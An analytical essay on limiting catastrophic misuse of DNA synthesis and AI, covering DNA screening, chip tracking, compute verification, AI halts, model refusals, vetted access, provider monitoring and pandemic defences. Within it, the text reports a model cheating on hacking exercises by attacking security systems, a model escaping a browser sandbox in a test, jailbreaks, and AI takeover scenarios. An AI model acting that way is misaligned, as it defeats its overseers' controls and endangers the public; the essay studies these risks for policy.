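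Even with an American law, foreign suppliers could still sell DNA without screening orders. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which proposes putting screening on the agenda of US-China talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign firms might adopt screening without a treaty if the United States made it a condition of selling to American customers. This would give firms with many American customers a strong reason to comply, but it would not give firms without any a reason to do so.

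Screening DNA orders barely intrudes on people outside biology. Researchers lose more privacy, because suppliers keep records of who ordered what for eight years, and a flagged order can bring an innocent scientist to the FBI's attention. A government could use those records to find out which laboratories study a politically awkward subject, but it would learn nothing about most citizens.

The check may become broader. Monrad and colleagues want to combine signs of misuse from other parts of the supply chain, beginning with contract laboratories, automated laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and to find ways to pass them to the police. This is a sensible response to plotters who split their orders, but it would also combine records about one profession in the way that Amodei opposed for the whole population.

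### DNA made on a laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from a supplier. DNA Script, which sells one that produces short strands within hours, has announced distributors for Latin America, South Korea and Japan, partly to serve researchers who wait too long for deliveries. Each machine sold adds a place where DNA is made, which makes the second condition for a chokepoint harder to meet.

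The new American policy aims to build screening into DNA synthesizers. A synthesizer that a federally funded laboratory buys must refuse any job that an approved screening tool has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. Cryptographic screening is especially useful here because no supplier needs to read the order. The laboratory could keep its design entirely to itself, and the machine would receive only a decision on whether to proceed.

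Machines already in use are a harder problem. Gronvall notes that the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old machines but does not require them to. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists earlier American expectations that suggest a partial remedy. Manufacturers were to keep track of machines that changed hands and sell proprietary chemicals only to legitimate users. If a machine runs only on its maker's supplies, those supplies are a second chokepoint until someone else learns to make them. Monrad and colleagues say their plan requires securing these machines, but they know of nobody who works on it full-time.

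### What inspectors could learn about AI training

Developers of the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips. Kembery quotes Sastry and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at about 5. If those figures are right, rules covering only these three would reach about 95 per cent of that capacity.

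Inspectors could begin with a register in which the manufacturer records each chip's serial number and buyer, and owners report when they sell or scrap one. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking shipments and inventories in this way, and confirming that owners have taken obsolete chips out of service.

Paper records can be false, so Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips to help confirm their own location, using a change to their built-in software. One method relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip returns it signed with a secret key. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than:

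*distance = 300 × t / 2 kilometres*

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's answer 4 milliseconds after querying it, the chip is within 600 kilometres, which rules out China. A smuggler can delay the answer, but he can't make it travel faster than light. To fake the chip's location, he would have to extract its key and answer from a different machine near the server. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks on advanced chips that American companies export.

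A chip's location does not show what the chip is doing. To show that, a data centre would need hardware that measures the computation and reports only an agreed fact, such as whether a training run has exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

| Measure | What inspectors learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns how many chips | What the chips are doing |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Its work and its users |
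| Usage report | How much computation a training run used | The data, the model and customers' conversations |
| Site visit | The number and layout of the machines | Private data, if the inspectors can't read the machines' memory |

The third row matters most for privacy because the data centres that train models often also serve the public. An inspector with free access to their memory could read millions of people's questions to a chatbot, but not if the inspector received only a total.

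He would still need a way to check the total. Suppose the developer has to seal a digital fingerprint of the model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then pick some intervals at random, and a secure on-site machine repeats the work and reports only whether the results match, so neither the model nor the training data leaves the building. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, 60 random checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false interval.

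These checks work only on chips that inspectors know about, and a government could hide a data centre. Researchers at RAND therefore proposed in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states should also rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers, alongside the chips' own security features and separate monitoring devices. Much of this equipment is not ready. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology for confidently verifying a Chinese halt does not yet exist. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up development of this technology so that governments that distrust one another could make agreements. Their support is more persuasive because they are unsure whether slowing AI down would be worthwhile.

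### Why the perimeter widens

Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs. Nothing comparable fixes how much computation an AI system needs, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* operations today will take this many after *n* years:

*C / gⁿ*

Kembery cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves about every 8.4 months, with a plausible range from 5.3 to 13 months, so *g* is about 2.7 and probably between 1.9 and 4.8. The table starts with a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Its chip counts are based on the assumptions that training lasts 90 days and that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for Nvidia's H100.

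| Yearly fall in the requirement | Operations needed after five years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1.9 times | 4 × 10²⁴ | 1,300 |
| 2.7 times | 7 × 10²³ | 225 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 4.8 times | 4 × 10²² | 13 |
| 6 times | 1 × 10²² | 4 |

At first, inspectors would have to find sites with 32,000 chips, which need so much power and cooling that they are hard to conceal. If the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, then after five years inspectors would be looking for 130 chips, which a university or medium-sized company might own for ordinary reasons. If it fell sixfold each year, they would be looking for four, which fit in one workstation. A single chip would be enough after about nine and a half years at the slower rate and less than six at the faster. Chips are also improving, which these figures leave out. Kembery cites an estimate that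 the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, so that by 2029 someone could match the best models of 2024 for the price of a family car.

A capability dangerous enough to justify inspecting large data centres is just as dangerous when it runs on a small machine. To keep it under control, a government would have to lower its threshold for inspection year after year, and each step would subject more owners with innocent purposes to inspection. Eventually it would need to know what people were running at home. It could require every computer to carry software that reported forbidden work, but that would repeat the dispute over Apple's plan to scan photographs, and the monitoring would cover all computing rather than one kind of image.

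The trend could end if progress reaches a ceiling, as Kembery allows. The estimates also describe general performance, so a particular dangerous skill might become possible with few chips much sooner or much later than they suggest. Even at the slowest rate in the table, though, the number of chips needed falls by 96 per cent in five years. Controls on chips therefore work only for a time, and how long depends mostly on *g*.

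### Surveillance under a halt

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out technical measures that would let governments jointly stop dangerous AI work. MIRI campaigns for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. Such a halt would be the most demanding use of the chokepoint, because it would have to hold everywhere and for as long as the danger lasted.

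Paul Christiano, who helped invent a training technique behind ChatGPT and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, supported it in three public lectures in November 2026. He said there was a high risk of AI systems taking control from humans within three years. He put the chance at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he called any such number subjective. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, while governments and companies build the security and institutions they would need to stop later. His third lecture proposes measures including transparency, shared safety standards and international coordination.

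Christiano says that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, there is a good chance that somebody would steal the system or the techniques for building it, according to a summary of his interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief might never need a data centre large enough to attract inspectors. A halt would therefore be much easier to verify if it began before anyone had built such a system.

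According to the same summary, Christiano wants to pause progress in the algorithms behind the most advanced AI, which would lower *g* in the erosion formula. If *g* fell from 3 to 1.5, the dangerous run would still need about 4,200 chips after five years instead of 130, and inspectors could keep ignoring small machines. But researchers can work on algorithms with a whiteboard, so verifying that they had stopped could mean monitoring what they published, whom they worked for and perhaps what they discussed. The government in Bostrom's story of the easy bomb faced the same problem when it tried to suppress nuclear physics.

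The strongest reason to call such a regime authoritarian is that a body deciding which computations and research people may carry out would hold great power over every industry that uses AI. Kembery, drawing on earlier writers, warns that over-regulation could let some people's values dominate and compromise liberal democracy. Fist and colleagues, who favour preparing to slow down if necessary, also want to avoid a regulator that somebody could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. Enforcement abroad adds to the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to threaten rivals' AI projects with sabotage, from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They present this as deterrence between powers, but a global halt might need similar threats against a country that refused to join.

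Supporters of a halt can answer that it would interfere very little with most people. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and the public could keep using today's chatbots as before. The inspectors would visit a few corporations and governments, which are among the world's most powerful organisations and not the usual victims of a police state. Allowing development to continue also has political dangers. MIRI lists concentration of power among the risks of advanced AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. Christiano's reply would be stronger, since he regards an AI takeover as the end of human self-determination.

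The answer is convincing for a short halt. With *g* at 3, a run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 after two years, and inspectors could still concentrate on large sites. After ten years it would need less than one chip, and the critics would be right unless research had slowed too. Rodriguez's assurance about ordinary chatbots also becomes harder to keep. Kembery notes that advanced models might discover more efficient algorithms. To prevent that, someone would have to stop users from using existing models for AI research, which means checking at least some of what they ask.

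A halt with a fixed end, renewable only by a fresh vote, would therefore be less dangerous to liberty than an indefinite one, just as expiry dates limit the danger of other surveillance powers. But the end date would be credible only if governments used the time to make advanced AI safer or to find some other protection. Otherwise they would face the same threat when the halt expired, and creating it would take less computation.

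### The four questions

| Question | DNA screening | Monitoring of large data centres | Long global halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which threats does it stop? | Attacks that need synthetic DNA from a participating supplier or a locked machine | Unapproved training of the most advanced models | Systems more dangerous than today's, while the threshold holds |
| Who learns what about whom? | Suppliers see biologists' orders, and the police see the flagged ones | Inspectors see chip locations and totals of computation | Inspectors see the same at first, then more about researchers and small owners |
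| How easily can someone turn it to repression? | With difficulty, since the records cover one profession | With difficulty, if the hardware reports only totals | More easily each year, as it reaches more people |
| How does it fail? | Split orders, redesigned sequences, unlocked machines or a careless supplier | Hidden sites, stolen models or more efficient training | A country that refuses, a leak of new methods or an expanding inspectorate |

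Controls on chips and DNA do little to stop a weapon that needs neither DNA nor a large computer. For the weapons they do cover, they would be less dangerous than the High-tech Panopticon if a tyrant seized them. A tyrant who captured a chip register or a supplier's order book would know where the processors were and what biologists had bought, but would not have recordings of what people had said at home.

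## Can AI models and their providers prevent misuse without monitoring everyone?

Controls on chips do little once a dangerous model exists. But most people use the best models through the company that made them. The company can train the model to refuse harmful requests, reserve its most dangerous abilities for vetted users, and monitor what everyone does with it. Refusal is the most private of these controls because it happens within the conversation and nobody else has to know.

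### Models that refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests and rewarding it for turning them down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5 per cent of cyber "jailbreaks" in OpenAI's tests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These jailbreaks are requests worded to trick a model into giving forbidden help with hacking.

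That is a large improvement, although OpenAI was testing its own product. A persistent attacker could still get through. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who made 20 attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, since a trick that fails once will often fail again, and one answer is rarely enough for an attack. But refusals clearly work better if the company notices failed attempts, closes the account and stops the same person from opening another. Doing so reduces users' privacy, because the company has to keep records of what they ask and know who they are.

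A model also can't tell from a question why somebody is asking it. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to extort it both want to know where the hospital's software is weak. Refusing to answer would deny the security team help in fixing those weaknesses, but answering would also help the gang exploit them.

### Agents that obey the law

Developers have to decide what an AI agent will do when its user wants something illegal. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) argues that agents should serve their users loyally, but only within the law. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever their user would benefit and would probably get away with it. A henchman would be a better accomplice than a person in some ways, because it would not betray its user in exchange for a shorter sentence, and the user might be able to erase its memory.

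O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if the government could trust privately controlled AI agents to act lawfully, it would have less reason to investigate the people using them. Inspectors could examine the product instead. The researchers suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent for high-stakes uses, especially government work, should first have to show that it follows the law. A laboratory could test this with invented cases, without reading real users' conversations.

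Law-following AI agents could also protect the public from the government. An aspiring dictator could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse his orders with AI agents that would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues also imagine an AI prison warden that tricks medical staff into withholding a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner goes blind. In the United States he could sue a human warden, but he might have no legal remedy against the software or the state. An agent designed to obey the law would refuse to trick the staff.

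Law-following agents protect people only from what the law forbids. US agencies can lawfully buy the records that Amodei worries about, so a law-following agent could combine them into a profile of each American. If a legislature made the High-tech Panopticon compulsory, law-following agents would operate it. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer the law to a company's own values because elected legislatures make laws, but that argument is weak in a dictatorship. Many steps towards an attack are also legal, so an agent asked only to order laboratory equipment may have no reason to object.

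No one knows how to guarantee that an advanced agent will obey the law. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail, and that some customers would prefer an agent willing to break the law for them. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) critically examines whether the idea is technically feasible, as well as its legal premise that software could have legal duties without being a legal person. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) call law-following systems only "plausibly desirable".

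Some evidence suggests that training can make agents more restrained. OpenAI gave its models very difficult hacking exercises in which they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With the usual safeguards switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. But staying within the limits of an exercise is easier than obeying a whole legal system, and a model might behave differently outside a test.

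### Astra's restricted features

OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. The company said that Astra, with suitable tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test, it broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

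OpenAI therefore released the model in tiers. According to OpenAI's help page, ordinary users get Astra with standard safeguards and can use it for work such as reviewing and repairing code. A small group of "alpha testers" received its full cyber abilities first. Fortune (2026) reported that the group included the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the companies. OpenAI planned to extend access for advanced defensive work later through a tier called Daybreak Blue.

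Applicants for trusted access must reveal a good deal about themselves. Individuals must submit a government identity document, undergo bank-style identity checks, and share signals such as the condition of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The company Persona carries out the checks. Since September, individual members have also had to log in with a physical security key, which makes a vetted account harder to steal.

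Organisations must identify themselves and explain what they want to do. OpenAI's terms permit only legitimate, authorised defensive work and require them to report any important change in the information they gave. OpenAI can end their access at its sole discretion. Government users get separate terms that forbid offensive operations, but the public has no obvious way to check whether an intelligence agency is complying.

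Vetting might be worth the trouble because it limits how many people can use a model's dangerous abilities. At Bostrom's rate of one would-be destroyer per million people, a model with 100 million users would have about 100 of them. If only 10,000 people could use the dangerous abilities, the expected number would be 0.01, or 0.5 if would-be destroyers were 50 times as likely as anyone else to get in. Ordinary criminals are far more common, so some will probably get through. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

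The system shuts out people who can't prove who they are or won't give up their anonymity, such as a security researcher hiding from a hostile government. It may also exclude capable amateurs who have no employer to vouch for their work. Mistakes can exclude approved users too. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user wrote that he had lost access through a fault that OpenAI confirmed, and that a new check then found him ineligible. One complaint doesn't show how common such errors are, but it illustrates how a provider's sole discretion over access can affect someone whose work depends on the tool. The staggered release frustrated enough users that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

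Like the background checks on laboratory staff, this vetting affects only the people who apply. It would affect more people if companies put more of their models' ordinary abilities behind an identity check. OpenAI already asks some developers outside the cyber programme for a government document and possibly a selfie. A company that holds both a person's identity and their conversations has a much more revealing record than one that holds either alone.

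### What the provider sees

Automatic classifiers do most of the monitoring, and they can block an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI also uses classifiers that examine the model's internal activity. Others check an agent's reasoning and actions, and stop the agent if it seems to be exceeding its authority. For users it considers high-risk, the company looks at more context, because someone can spread a forbidden project over several harmless-looking conversations. OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

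*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the multi-stage system of the same name, with which Anthropic studies how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations.

1. An AI model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups summaries with similar meanings and discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
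3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
4. Another check removes any description that still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that analysts can browse.

The researchers tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on known topics. It assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. A run covering 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing ten of each person's conversations a day would cost about $1.80 per person per year. Bostrom's hypothetical figure for the Panopticon was $140.

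The privacy results are encouraging but less conclusive. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final descriptions, but each description covers a group of conversations, so the audit checked far fewer descriptions than conversations. If each group held 50 conversations, there were only 100 descriptions, and by the rule of thumb used earlier, up to 3 per cent of all descriptions could still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues say they can't easily offer a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy, because Clio produces rich text. An audit for accidental leaks also doesn't measure what a determined attacker could extract, which *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies.

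Anthropic removes some of these protections when it looks for misuse. In safety investigations, Clio keeps the small groups and skips the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A few designated employees may then read flagged conversations. Anthropic found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines this way. No single conversation broke the rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time would have missed the scheme.

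Clio is much less useful against a lone attacker. Tamkin and colleagues say it can't find rare behaviour, such as a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. Catching a lone attacker therefore depends on classifiers, which flag some harmless conversations and miss some harmful ones. Using Clio, Anthropic found that its classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had also flagged only 60 per cent of a group of conversations asking for an extremely violent and sexual novel. Anthropic may have improved them since 2024, but a classifier's flag doesn't establish what a user intends.

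### When a company becomes the watcher

A classifier that scores a conversation without storing it is similar to a sniffer dog, which detects contraband without exposing anything else. But a provider that stores readable conversations under users' names is running intrusive surveillance, even if its staff almost never read them. Tools such as Clio reduce what analysts see, but a new owner, a thief or a government with a court order could still get the stored conversations. How long a company keeps conversations therefore matters at least as much as how carefully it searches them.

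Anthropic's monitoring before the 2024 US elections shows that monitoring for misuse can extend to ordinary political activity. The company had a model pick out conversations about American politics and voting, ran Clio on them and removed some accounts. It was looking for disinformation and other unexpected harms, but most of the accounts it removed had been used for general campaigning, such as writing campaign material. That broke Anthropic's rules, though such work is usually legal and is part of democratic politics. The company had a reasonable motive, since AI can produce political messages in enormous quantities. Still, critics of surveillance fear that governments will do what Anthropic did here, which was to search for political conversations and act against the people who had them.

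Users agree to a company's terms and can choose another provider, which they can't do with a police force. That choice matters less if every leading provider monitors in the same way, or if people need AI for their jobs. Large customers have more bargaining power. Anthropic's safety runs excluded some trusted organisations whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. These contracts protect the organisations' secrets, but a plotter inside one of them would face less scrutiny than a student using the free version.

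### Telling the police

In 2026, after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canadians debated when an AI company should tell the police about a user. Closing a dangerous person's account protects the company's service but may do nothing for the intended victim, because the user can switch to another chatbot or carry out the plan without one. If a company has good evidence that someone is about to kill, it may be the only outsider able to warn anyone.

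The first objection to reporting is the number of innocent people it would affect. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and its classifier is as accurate as the detector described earlier. It flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If employees read every flagged conversation, correctly dismiss 99 per cent of the innocent users and keep 90 per cent of the plotters, the police receive reports on about 89 plotters and 1,000 innocent people, or one plotter in every 12 reports. That is enough to justify a careful inquiry, but not an armed raid. Employees will also have read the private conversations of about 100,000 innocent people.

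Some of those people would be novelists, and others would describe violent thoughts because they wanted help resisting them. If they expected a visit from the police, they might stop asking for help. East Germany's experience suggests that fear of informers can damage trust for decades, although a company that reports a few imminent threats is very different from the Stasi.

The effect of a legal duty to report threats on privacy would depend heavily on whether providers had to look for them. A duty to report only what employees have already seen would add no monitoring, but a duty to look for threats would require every provider to search every conversation, much as the European Commission once proposed for private messages. Even the narrower duty could distort a company's behaviour. If the law punished a company for failing to report a killer but not for reporting an innocent person, it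 would report almost anyone who worried its employees. Or it might delete its records quickly or stop reviewing conversations so that it had nothing to report.

The best compromise is probably a duty to report only specific, credible and imminent threats to life, with human review before any report and published figures on how many reports prove useful. Even that rule would be dangerous in a country where the police treat criticism of the government as a threat. A company that operates worldwide would need to be willing to refuse demands to report such criticism, or to leave the country.

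### Models that run beyond anyone's view

None of these controls is dependable for open-weight models, which people can run on private computers where no provider can check who is using them or what they ask. Leicht reports in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after the company had explained how its classifiers would block dangerous requests. He points out that this approach will never work for open models, because users can remove such guardrails through training.

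The same features make open models valuable for privacy. Kembery notes that a small model running on a person's own device avoids the privacy problems of sending data to a cloud company. A patient could ask about an embarrassing illness without leaving a record on anyone's server.

A government could stop developers from releasing dangerous models. This intrudes on very few people, because officials need to deal only with the developers. Once a model is released, intervening is nearly useless, because recovering every copy would mean searching private computers. Controls on release also have to work in every country where someone could publish a comparable model, and Leicht observes that the leading open models are Chinese.

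Leicht also worries that such restrictions would concentrate power. He expects officials to extend their control from open models to paid services and data centres, citing a reasonable security concern at each step. A government that controlled the most advanced AI could then use it to monitor chips and rival developers, and so keep its lead. His forecast assumes that each restriction will lead to another, which is not inevitable. He accepts that the security risks are real, but wants independent evaluators, civilian agencies and Congress to share oversight so that power is less concentrated. He also recommends research into separating dangerous abilities from general ones, so that developers could release useful models that lack the dangerous abilities and make those abilities hard to add back.

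Others would allow release and rely on obstacles outside the model, such as DNA screening and repaired software. This protects the privacy of people who use AI, but it works only where those obstacles exist. Tiered access can help put them in place. While the best closed models are still ahead of open ones, defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model that nobody supervises. The restriction achieves little if defenders don't use that time.

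Releasing a model's weights is a reasonable risk when the model gives an attacker little help that he couldn't get elsewhere. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that mid-2025 models may have given novices little such help in biology, though its estimate was imprecise. Releasing a model that could reliably guide a novice in making a pandemic virus would be reckless. Before releasing a model's weights, developers should therefore test it with its refusals and other safeguards removed, because that is how an attacker would use it. Only models that fail should face restrictions. A general ban on open models would deprive millions of people of a private tool because of abilities that most of those models don't have.

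### The four questions

| Question | Refusals and law-following | Vetted access | Provider monitoring | Limits on open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which threats does it stop? | Requests or actions the model recognises as harmful or illegal | Misuse of restricted abilities by people without access | Repeated or coordinated misuse, and some individual plots | Misuse of models that nobody has yet released |
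| Who learns what about whom? | Nobody needs to learn anything | The company learns applicants' identities and work | The company can learn what users ask, and the police what it reports | Officials learn about developers and their models |
| How easily can someone turn it to repression? | A developer can train the model to refuse dissidents, or a legislature can change the law | The company or government can deny critics access | Very easily, if the company keeps readable conversations | A government can reserve powerful AI for itself |
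| How does it fail? | Jailbreaks, retraining or harmless-looking steps | Stolen accounts, malicious insiders or wrongful exclusion | False alarms, missed plots or a move to another model | A leak, or release in another country |

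## Can society be made hard enough to attack that prevention matters less?

Some attackers will get past any control on AI models, chips or DNA, because models leak and suppliers make mistakes. How much that matters depends on what each attacker can then do:

*expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success*

Surveillance and chokepoints reduce the number of attempted attacks or their chance of success. Vaccines, clean air and well-made software can reduce the harm each successful attack does. A defence that cuts this harm by 90 per cent lowers expected harm as much as a police force that stops nine attackers in ten. A society with both would suffer 1 per cent of the original harm, so it could tolerate its police missing far more plots.

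Hardening looks weaker if we spread probability evenly over possible weapons, as Bostrom does. Cutting the harm of each attack to a tenth then removes only about a quarter of the risk, the same as removing nine in ten attackers. But a contagious germ causes an epidemic only if it spreads easily enough, so moderately reducing how easily it spreads can prevent one altogether.

### Building the protection first

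Bostrom calls for differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially those that reduce existential risks. This makes sense even if humanity will eventually invent everything it can, because the order still matters. It requires some idea of what an invention will do, so Bostrom adjusts his urn metaphor to give the balls different textures, which offer a clue to their colour before anyone draws them. For example, we can predict that better air filters will mostly protect people.

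Bostrom argues that scientists affect when discoveries are made, even if, as they often say, somebody else would make them eventually. Otherwise, he says, their work would be a waste of time. Even a month's delay could matter if a technology is dangerous every month until a defence exists. Suppose a weapon arrives in year 5 and the defence in year 12, with a 2 per cent yearly chance of a devastating attack in between. The total risk is 13 per cent. Delaying the weapon by three years and bringing the defence forward by two would cut the gap to two years and the risk to 4 per cent.

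### Armour for the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that defences should focus more on protecting potential victims, which he calls "armor the sheep", and less on hunting attackers. He was responding to a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, an AI that controls most of the world secretly infects almost everyone with engineered germs in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray.

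Buterin objects that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* replies that all the best AIs in the scenario are allies, so they would also be designing the defences and could do it badly or not at all. Buterin accepts much of this. His defences work only if local authorities independent of the leading AI run physical security, if that AI can't hack all of them at once, and if it can't persuade people that they don't need protection. He concedes that defence is unrealistic if one developer gets far ahead of everyone else.

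He argues against universal surveillance because a powerful AI could take over a central defence and use it to attack. An AI that captured the High-tech Panopticon would know where everybody was and what they had said. If it captured a city's air filters, it could switch them off, but it couldn't use them to find its opponents.

Privacy can be a defence for the same reason. Blackmailers and AIs built to manipulate people are less effective if they can't obtain their victims' messages, movements and medical histories. A central archive of everyone's lives would supply all three. Buterin wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them of deception, and he cites a Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses the broader aim of "sanctuary technology", which provides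 safety without taking away freedom. Privacy still protects plotters from the police, so it helps most against attackers who need information about their victims.

### How two modest measures can stop an epidemic

A germ's reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose it is 3, cleaner air cuts transmission by 50 per cent, and protective equipment cuts what remains by 40 per cent:

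*3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9*

Each infected person now infects fewer than one other, so the outbreak shrinks. The table uses a simple model in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, people become immune after one infection, and nobody changes their behaviour.

| Measures | Reproduction number | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 94% |
| Equipment alone | 1.8 | 73% |
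| Cleaner air alone | 1.5 | 58% |
| Both | 0.9 | Close to zero |

With both measures, each initial case leads to about ten cases in total, including itself. An attacker who infected 1,000 people in airports would cause about 10,000 infections instead of billions. The police would still want to catch him, but failing to would no longer endanger civilization.

Slightly weaker measures, however, would not prevent an epidemic. If they cut transmission by only 45 and 35 per cent, the reproduction number would be about 1.07, and 13 per cent of people, or about a billion worldwide, would eventually catch the disease. The effect also depends on where the measures operate. If half of all infections happen at home, lamps that prevent 80 per cent of infections everywhere else reduce the total by only 40 per cent.

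Buterin is more ambitious, suggesting that better air quality could cut transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, within his overall estimate of 10- to 20-fold. An 18-fold cut would stop an epidemic of a disease as contagious as measles, which has a reproduction number of about 15, but a tenfold cut would not. His figures are rough guesses about technologies that are still being developed.

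### Watching germs instead of people

Kevin Esvelt, one of the scientists who pointed out gaps in the new American DNA rules, sets out a detailed plan for biological defence in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He proposes keeping dangerous knowledge and materials away from attackers while governments build systems to detect outbreaks and prevent infection.

The usual laboratory tests look for germs that scientists already know. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample without needing to know what is there, as CFG's *Reinforcing biosecurity* explains. Esvelt proposes using it every day on wastewater from major airports and arriving flights. Software would count short genetic fragments and look for any that made up an exponentially growing share at one site or appeared at several sites. An attacker could redesign a virus to evade a test for a known sequence, but the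 virus would still have to spread to cause a pandemic, and this method could detect that spread. It could also catch a germ that, like HIV, infects people long before they fall ill. Ordinary winter viruses also spread exponentially, so scientists would have to investigate each rising sequence before raising the alarm.

Sewage from a large airport mixes material from thousands of people, so a rising virus count doesn't identify anyone. But sequencing everything in the sewage includes human DNA, which could expose individuals if a laboratory sampled a single house or a small group, kept the human sequences and compared them with a DNA database. A sample from one aircraft is a borderline case because the airline has a passenger list. Sampling only large populations and deleting human sequences immediately would keep the monitoring focused on germs. A government that wanted to search for particular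 people would have to change both rules.

Once sequencing has found a germ, people need to know whether it is near them. Esvelt proposes a phone app that stays inactive until an emergency. Phones would then exchange random codes with others nearby and keep encrypted records. The app could tell people, without naming anybody, that a friend of a friend of a friend had tested positive, so they could take precautions before the infection reached them.

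### Surviving until a vaccine arrives

Scientists can design some vaccines within a day of reading a virus's genome, but testing, making and distributing them takes much longer. Governments have set a target of 100 days. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of COVID-19, it had infected a quarter of Americans and perhaps half of Europeans. An attacker could spread a virus faster by releasing it in several airports at once, and could design it to resist known vaccines.

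Slowing transmission makes fast vaccines far more useful. In 100 days, 100 initial cases become about 100 million if infections double every five days, but about 100,000 if they double every ten.

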